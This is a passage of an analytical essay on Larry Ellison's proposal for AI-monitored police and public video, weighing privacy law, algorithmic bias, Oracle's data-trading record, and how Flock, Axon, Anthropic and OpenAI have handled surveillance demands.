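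Landymore and Blaze Media both had reason to doubt Oracle in particular, because it had agreed in July 2024 to pay $115 million to settle a lawsuit over its collection and sale of personal data. Oracle denied wrongdoing. The case concerned consumer data, so it is only indirect evidence of how Oracle would treat police video.

A more general problem is that the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, restrains the government but not normally private companies. Guariglia warns that agencies use this gap to buy information they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House of Representatives passed a bill to ban such purchases in 2024, by 219 votes to 199, and Guariglia was still urging Congress to enact it two years later. The gap matters most for privately owned cameras, such as those in the doorbells that some reports added to Ellison's list.

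Police and citizens also have unequal access to the footage, although Hetzner took Ellison to mean that cameras would put them on an equal footing by watching both. A police chief can open footage of officers or citizens, but 404 Media notes that state laws differ on whether journalists and police accountability groups can obtain it. A citizen who wants to prove that an officer lied may struggle to get a video that the department's software has already examined.

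There is still a reasonable case for Ellison's scheme. Police departments already keep body-camera video on private companies' servers, so Oracle's role would not be new. As Koebler concedes, it is well documented that some officers switch off their cameras before misbehaving, and a camera that only appears to switch off would catch them. Requiring a court order also protects the officer better than the usual arrangement, in which a supervisor can open any recording. The sealed video would be easier to defend if the officer's friends knew about the recording and the system erased it after a few weeks unless someone had complained.

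### Errors fall unevenly

404 Media lists failures in the kinds of systems Ellison praised. Facial recognition has misidentified Black men. Police have rushed to false gunshot alerts, and weapon detectors in schools have flagged notebooks and missed real weapons. Drones sent as first responders have filmed homeless encampments, house parties and a person "bouncing a ball against a garage". These examples date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models make fewer mistakes of some kinds. Greater accuracy would not prevent the drone cases, because the drones correctly filmed what the police had sent them to film.

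Software can also affect two neighbourhoods unequally while making mistakes at the same rate in both. Imagine two districts with equal populations, one with 40 public cameras and the other with 10, and software that raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours of video. The first district produces 960 hours of video a day and gets a false alarm almost daily, while the second produces 240 hours and gets one about every four days. Residents of the first district face four times as many mistaken visits from the police. If officers record minor offences during those visits, the recorded offences will appear to justify the extra cameras.

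Lukens, the former police chief, describes a similar loop in Police1. Predictive policing software learns from past crime records, which contain more crime from areas that police have patrolled too heavily. The software then predicts more crime in those areas, and the department sends more patrols there.

Bias can also come from the user's instructions. Stanley imagines someone typing "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood" into a vision-language model. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would do more harm than one that often failed to.

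Human officers are also biased and make mistakes, and they leave less evidence of it. An auditor can run the same video through a program twice, measure its errors for different groups and compare versions, which is impossible with an officer's hunch. Using software to review every officer's stops might also expose discrimination that supervisors now miss. These advantages depend on someone checking the alerts. Guariglia warns that officials short of time or interest approve the AI's output without checking it. Stanley warns that models could lead to false accusations if they remain unreliable but work well enough that people stop double-checking them.

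### A former police chief's verdict

Lukens's response deserves more attention than most because he supports AI in policing and knows how a department works. In Police1, he called Ellison's insights "brilliant and thought-provoking" and agreed with much of the sales pitch. He wants AI to take over paperwork and other office tasks so that officers can spend more time with the public. He also sees value in connected devices that track equipment, public data dashboards, and software that transcribes video or supports officers on the street.

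Lukens disagrees with the parts that made headlines. Cameras in schools raise Fourth Amendment problems and may conflict with school policies against recording children, and the police cannot always get the footage. Always-on cameras leave officers with no reasonable expectation of privacy, which their unions may not have realised. Lukens accepts that AI could help supervise officers, but he would use it for mentoring because studies link administrative oversight to stress and staff shortages. Drones arrive quickly and gather useful information, but an officer still has to come and intervene. A caller's phone can often supply live video with less legal risk. He thinks using drones to look for forest fires or arson is feasible in some cases.

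Lukens also warned of "a fine line between promoting best behavior and creating a chilling effect". He advised letting the technology assist human judgement within constitutional limits, but his account of those limits relied on a decision that a higher panel of the same court had already overturned.

### The Baltimore ruling

In 2020 the police in Baltimore, Maryland, tested a programme in which aeroplanes photographed most of the city in daylight for many hours a week. Each person appeared as a dot, too blurred to recognise. But analysts could start from a crime scene, follow the dots backwards and forwards in time, and use cameras on the ground to identify the people. The contractor kept the images for 45 days. A group of community activists sued in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*.

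In November 2020, a panel of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit voted two to one against halting the programme. That ruling, which Lukens cites, treated the invasion of privacy as minimal because the images did not identify anyone. In June 2021 the full court reversed it. The majority held that accessing the data was a search, because the images let police reconstruct people's movements over days and weeks, and that doing so without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. It drew on *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 decision in which the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term records of a mobile phone's location. The programme was unlawful even though people appeared only as blurred dots, because a dot that returns to the same house every night is easy to identify.

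The court distinguished the aerial programme from ordinary security cameras, which it did not forbid, and from officers who follow a suspect for a while. A single body camera, which records wherever one officer goes, is probably permitted. Hundreds of body cameras, patrol cars, drones and fixed cameras feeding one searchable archive would come closer to the Baltimore system. They would leave more gaps in coverage than the aeroplanes did but would also show faces. It is unsettled whether a court would treat such a network the same way. The ruling binds federal courts in only five states, and in July 2021 the appeals court for the Seventh Circuit allowed the police to watch a man's home with fixed cameras for about 18 months without a warrant.

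If courts follow the Baltimore reasoning, police would need a judge's approval before searching stored video. Ellison had proposed a similar rule for footage of officers' bathroom breaks. Applied to the public, that rule would let cameras record continuously but require a warrant before anyone used the archive to trace a person's movements. It would not settle whether AI analysis of every frame as it arrives is itself a search, and Ellison's system depends on such analysis.

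## What the episode shows about the technology industry

Critics have often quoted Ellison as if he spoke for more than Oracle, and Constantin placed him in a growing group of executives who think people behave better when watched. The remarks would reveal the industry's attitudes only if they reflected Ellison's general views, Oracle acted on those views, and other companies shared them. There is most support for the claim that the remarks reflect his general views, and least for the claim that other companies share them.

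### Ellison's record

Ellison had been promoting central government databases for 23 years before the speech. Ten days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he told a San Francisco television station that Americans needed a national identity card with a digitised photograph and thumbprint. Airports would use a database to confirm the holder's identity. He said in the interview, quoted on the mailing list Politech (2001), that Oracle would supply the software "absolutely free".

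That October he set out the plan in *The Wall Street Journal*, proposing to merge many agencies' records into "a single national file". Jewish World Review quoted him as offering the software "with no strings attached". But Rosen's *Silicon Valley's Spy Game* (2002), a magazine article based partly on an interview with Ellison, reports that Oracle would charge for upgrades and maintenance. Nextgov's *Oracle's special offer* (2001) reports that he also offered the immigration service free software and experts for a system to track foreigners entering and leaving the country.

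The cards would have been voluntary for citizens and compulsory for foreigners, according to *National ID Cards at Center of Civil Liberties Debate* (Weinberg, 2001). Citizens who declined the card would still have been in the database, because it would have combined records that agencies already held. Neither the White House nor congressional leaders had endorsed the card by late October. Ellison later told an Oracle conference that the company had delivered the free software, according to *Oracle Gives 'Unbreakable' Database To Feds* (Bartholomew), but a working national database would have required much more than the software.

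Ellison was blunter with Rosen. A 1974 law limited data sharing between agencies, to prevent the kind of dragnet that President Nixon had wanted to use against Vietnam War protesters. Ellison called such prohibitions "absurd" and said privacy was "already gone" because credit companies kept central files. He thought it was good if a system built to catch terrorists also caught bank robbers and fathers behind on child support. Rosen asked why the government couldn't store each fingerprint only on the card, which would let an airport check a traveller without giving the police everyone's prints to search. Ellison dismissed this, saying nobody had given him a substantive example of the harm. He expected a global database to exist within 20 years and to run on Oracle's software, "and we're going to track everything".

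In February 2025, five months after the analyst meeting, Ellison made a similar proposal by video link to Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, at a summit in Dubai. *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports his argument that a country's data might be spread over 3,000 databases, where an AI model cannot easily use it. If governments put health records, diagnostic data and even citizens' genomes in one place, he argued, AI could help doctors diagnose disease earlier and find better treatments at lower cost. He said it could also expose fraud and improve public services.

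Some of these benefits are plausible. A hospital that can see a patient's earlier scans doesn't need to repeat them, and comparing a list of benefit recipients with a death register can catch false claims. But neither requires putting all of a government's data in one place. Separate databases protect people mainly by limiting what each official can see, so a clerk looking for benefit fraud can't look up anyone's genome. Ellison wanted officials to be able to "ask whatever question you like", which would remove that protection.

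Ellison's 2024 remarks were therefore typical in that he has recommended centralizing data and played down the privacy risks whether the problem was terrorism, police brutality or health care. His promise that constant recording would put citizens "on their best behavior" is less typical, since in 2001 he wanted to identify dangerous people and in 2025 he wanted better services. His record shows a long-standing enthusiasm for central databases more clearly than a wish to control how ordinary people behave.

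Each proposal would also have created demand for something Oracle sells. The Register's *Make ID cards compulsory, urges Oracle boss* (2001) argued at the time that Ellison was looking after his shareholders by creating a new market. Rosen found that the US government provided 23% of Oracle's licensing revenue in the previous year. David Carey, a former senior CIA official whom Oracle had hired to sell security systems, told Rosen that the attacks had "made business a bit easier". Rosen still thought Ellison was sincere. Oracle had merged 130 of its own databases into one and, by Ellison's account, saved a billion dollars a year, so Ellison had reason to believe that governments would benefit from doing the same.

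### Oracle's business

Besides selling database software to other organisations, Oracle ran an advertising business that collected and traded data on consumers for about a decade. The law firm Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed on behalf of privacy advocates, alleges that Oracle gathered people's browsing records through cookies and through AddThis, a free sharing button on millions of websites, and bought records of purchases in shops. A system called the ID Graph then allegedly matched identifiers belonging to one person, such as a browser cookie, a phone's advertising number and a scrambled email address, into a profile that Oracle's customers could use to target that person across devices.

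Ellison had boasted about the ID Graph at an Oracle conference in 2016. "I believe 5 billion consumers are in our identity graph," he said, adding that there were two billion people to go. The plaintiffs used his words against Oracle, as iTnews' *Larry Ellison's words come back to haunt him in privacy lawsuit* reported. His figure was far too high, since only about 3.2 billion people were online at the time, as AdExchanger's *You Can Accuse Oracle Of A Lot Of Things* points out. Brian Monroe, the division's former head of cybersecurity, estimated that its main collection held 700 to 800 million people, not counting duplicates. Oracle's other collections did not bring the total close to 5 billion.

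The $115 million settlement of July 2024 covers US residents whose data Oracle collected, or offered through its advertising platforms, after 19 August 2018, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Endorses Oracle Privacy Settlement*. Oracle also agreed to stop saving what people type into forms on other companies' websites and to audit its customers' compliance with privacy rules, as Open Class Actions' *$115M Oracle Privacy Rights Class Action Settlement* explains. One class member objected that the sum was too small. The Ninth Circuit rejected the objection in *Katz-Lacabe v. Oracle America* in February 2026 and refused a rehearing the next month. No court decided whether Oracle had broken the law. The trial judge had said the claims "barely" survived Oracle's attempt to have them dismissed, so the payment is weak evidence that Oracle would have lost.

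Legal risk in Europe and poor sales elsewhere explain Oracle's exit from this business better than moral objections to tracking do. Oracle announced the end of its third-party data services in Europe in September 2020, weeks after campaigners there had sued it and a competitor under European privacy law, but it continued in the United States for almost four more years. In June 2024, the chief executive, Safra Catz, told investors that Oracle would leave advertising because its annual advertising revenue had fallen to about $300 million, as MarTech's *Oracle says goodbye to the adtech business* reported. Two years earlier, that revenue had reportedly been $2 billion, according to Marketing Dive. If Oracle's managers had come to think the tracking was wrong, they would presumably have stopped it in both places at once.

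Oracle's dealings in China show how hard it can be to tell what a company has sold from what it has only offered. In 2021 the journalist Mara Hvistendahl reported in The Intercept that Oracle had marketed its data-analysis software for police work in China, citing company presentations that described police uses. Oracle disputed this, saying the presentations contained ideas for winning business, not descriptions of real installations. Stern linked to The Intercept's series on Oracle and China when he wrote in September 2026 that Ellison runs a "global surveillance machine". That description is too strong if the evidence is a set of sales slides. But even by Oracle's account, the slides show that its sales staff were willing to seek business from police in China.

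Oracle has promised to protect data at TikTok. Ma reported in September 2025 that Oracle would oversee the security of the app's American business and its algorithm, the software that chooses which videos people see. The deal closed in January 2026 and gave Oracle 15% of the new American company. Oracle was still a co-owner when Stern wrote in September 2026. The arrangement is meant to keep Americans' data away from TikTok's Chinese parent, but it also makes Oracle responsible for detailed records of what a large part of the population watches. Neither Ma nor Stern reports that Oracle has used those records for surveillance, so its role in TikTok shows its growing influence but reveals little about its intentions.

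Not everyone at Oracle talked like Ellison. In 2002 Rosen asked seven people at its office near Washington who should decide the balance between privacy and access. After an awkward silence, Tim Hoechst, a senior vice president, replied, "At Oracle, we leave that to our customers to decide." Many technology companies could give the same answer, and it may be more typical of the industry than Ellison's enthusiasm. But a supplier that takes no position may be no safer for the people in the database than an enthusiastic one, because both will build whatever the customer orders.

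### Flock and Axon

Flock Safety, whose licence-plate cameras form a national network, has taken a side in the debate over surveillance. In a December 2025 email to police customers, its chief executive, Garrett Langley, said that Flock and the police were "under coordinated attack" from activists who wanted to "normalize lawlessness", and accused the activists of using public-records requests as a weapon. A customer made the email public. Stanley, a critic of Flock at the ACLU, quotes parts of it and notes that the company used to emphasise, and exaggerate, its product's privacy limits. Jim Williams, the police chief of Staunton, Virginia, replied to Langley that he did not feel under attack. He called residents' questions about how the police used their data "democracy in action".

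Axon, which makes Tasers and body-worn cameras, backed down from a plan to put armed drones in schools. In June 2022, days after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing drones that could fire Tasers inside schools. Most members of Axon's ethics board resigned, and Smith paused the project, saying the company would consult more widely. 404 Media attributes the retreat to the resignations and public outrage. Axon deserves some credit for creating a board that could embarrass the company, but Smith had announced the drones despite the board's objections.

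Axon's record on face recognition is similar. In 2019 it took the board's advice and kept the technology off its body cameras. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon cameras that could recognise faces. The company's restraint was temporary, though it may have been sincere, since the technology had become more accurate in those six years.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

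Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had relaxed its terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following events from the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. In early March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also covered defence contractors that used Claude for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's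 *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Amodei said publicly that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, but he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Anthropic's position was therefore narrower than opposition to all mass surveillance. The clause about Americans contained no equivalent promise to people outside the United States.

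The courts have disagreed, partly because the government used two legal powers. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found one of the designations unlawful and called it retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to think Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits does not pose the kind of risk the law covers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote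 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court was likely to agree.

Within days of Anthropic's refusal, its main competitor, OpenAI, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance. After criticism, the company added more explicit wording. Both companies said they opposed domestic mass surveillance, but they differed over whether existing law was a sufficient limit. This matters because agencies can buy data without a warrant, so using an AI model to analyse purchased location records for millions of people might be legal.

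The Pentagon's argument has some merit, since letting a private company decide how the armed forces may use a tool gives an unelected body a kind of veto. Guariglia wants Congress to settle the matter and told a subcommittee that lawmakers should step in when the military tries to override a company's guardrails. A decision by Congress would also protect the public from suppliers like Oracle that leave such questions to the customer.

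### Belief, interest and pressure

Executives may refuse or promote surveillance out of belief, for profit, or because employees, customers or courts force them to. These explanations overlap, since a lawsuit changes a company's behaviour mainly by making that behaviour expensive, and people tend to believe in what they sell. Even so, the explanations lead to different predictions.

A company acting on belief should keep its position when that costs money, and apply it even where nobody is checking. If it is following profit, its position should change with its product line. If it is yielding to pressure, the change should come soon after a resignation, a lost contract or a court case, and the company may reverse it once the pressure eases. Oracle's withdrawal from data trading in Europe and the fate of Axon's school drones both fit pressure, while Oracle's exit from data trading in America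 fits commercial interest. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on military drone video, Google pledged not to build surveillance technology that violated international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. That timing fits pressure, but a conviction that had weakened could produce the same sequence.

Anthropic's refusal is the strongest evidence of belief among these cases, because the company knew it was risking a large customer. But Anthropic also sells itself as the careful AI developer, and it could have lost employees and other clients by giving way. Its internal messages from February 2026 might show whether managers discussed principle or reputation. Its behaviour towards a less visible customer, such as a foreign police force that wanted the same kind of surveillance, might also show which mattered more. Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the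 ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If that is right, future silence from other companies will be hard to interpret, since some may privately agree with Anthropic but think it too dangerous to say so.

Nothing Ellison said in 2001, 2024 or 2025 required him to choose between his ideas and Oracle's profits. A useful test would be whether he would support a proposal that didn't benefit Oracle, such as a national database run by a competitor, or a warrant rule that made police searches of Oracle's archive slower and less frequent.

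### What a pitch to investors can reveal

Oracle's shares were already up 55% for the year on the day Ellison spoke, and had jumped 11% two days earlier after strong results from its cloud business, according to *Oracle's stock is surging—but another classic Silicon Valley firm is flailing* (McKenna, 2024). Investors wanted to hear that demand for computing would keep growing, and using AI to analyse video from every police officer, car and school would take a great deal of computing. The pitch shows that Ellison saw this as an attractive source of growth and did not expect the audience to object. Because he was speaking off the cuff, his remarks may also be a better guide to his assumptions than a statement edited by Oracle's lawyers.

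Ellison's remarks are a poor guide to facts. The "5 billion" boast shows how far he could stray from what his own staff knew. In 2024 he also described a live alarm for police misconduct, but Oracle's published product descriptions still didn't mention one two years later. The analysts' reaction reveals little about attitudes to surveillance, because their job was to estimate Oracle's revenue. A company's contracts, its default settings for keeping and sharing video, and lists of customers it has refused would be better evidence of what it is willing to do.

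Oracle, Flock, Axon, Anthropic and OpenAI are not a representative sample of the technology industry. They are in this comparison because they made news, and two of them are in the business of selling surveillance equipment. The comparison leaves out companies that accepted or turned down police work without publicity. Anthropic's refusal disproves the claim that every technology company will support domestic mass surveillance if a government asks. To find out what most companies would do, a researcher would have to choose the companies before knowing what they had said, then compare their contracts and the uses they prohibit.
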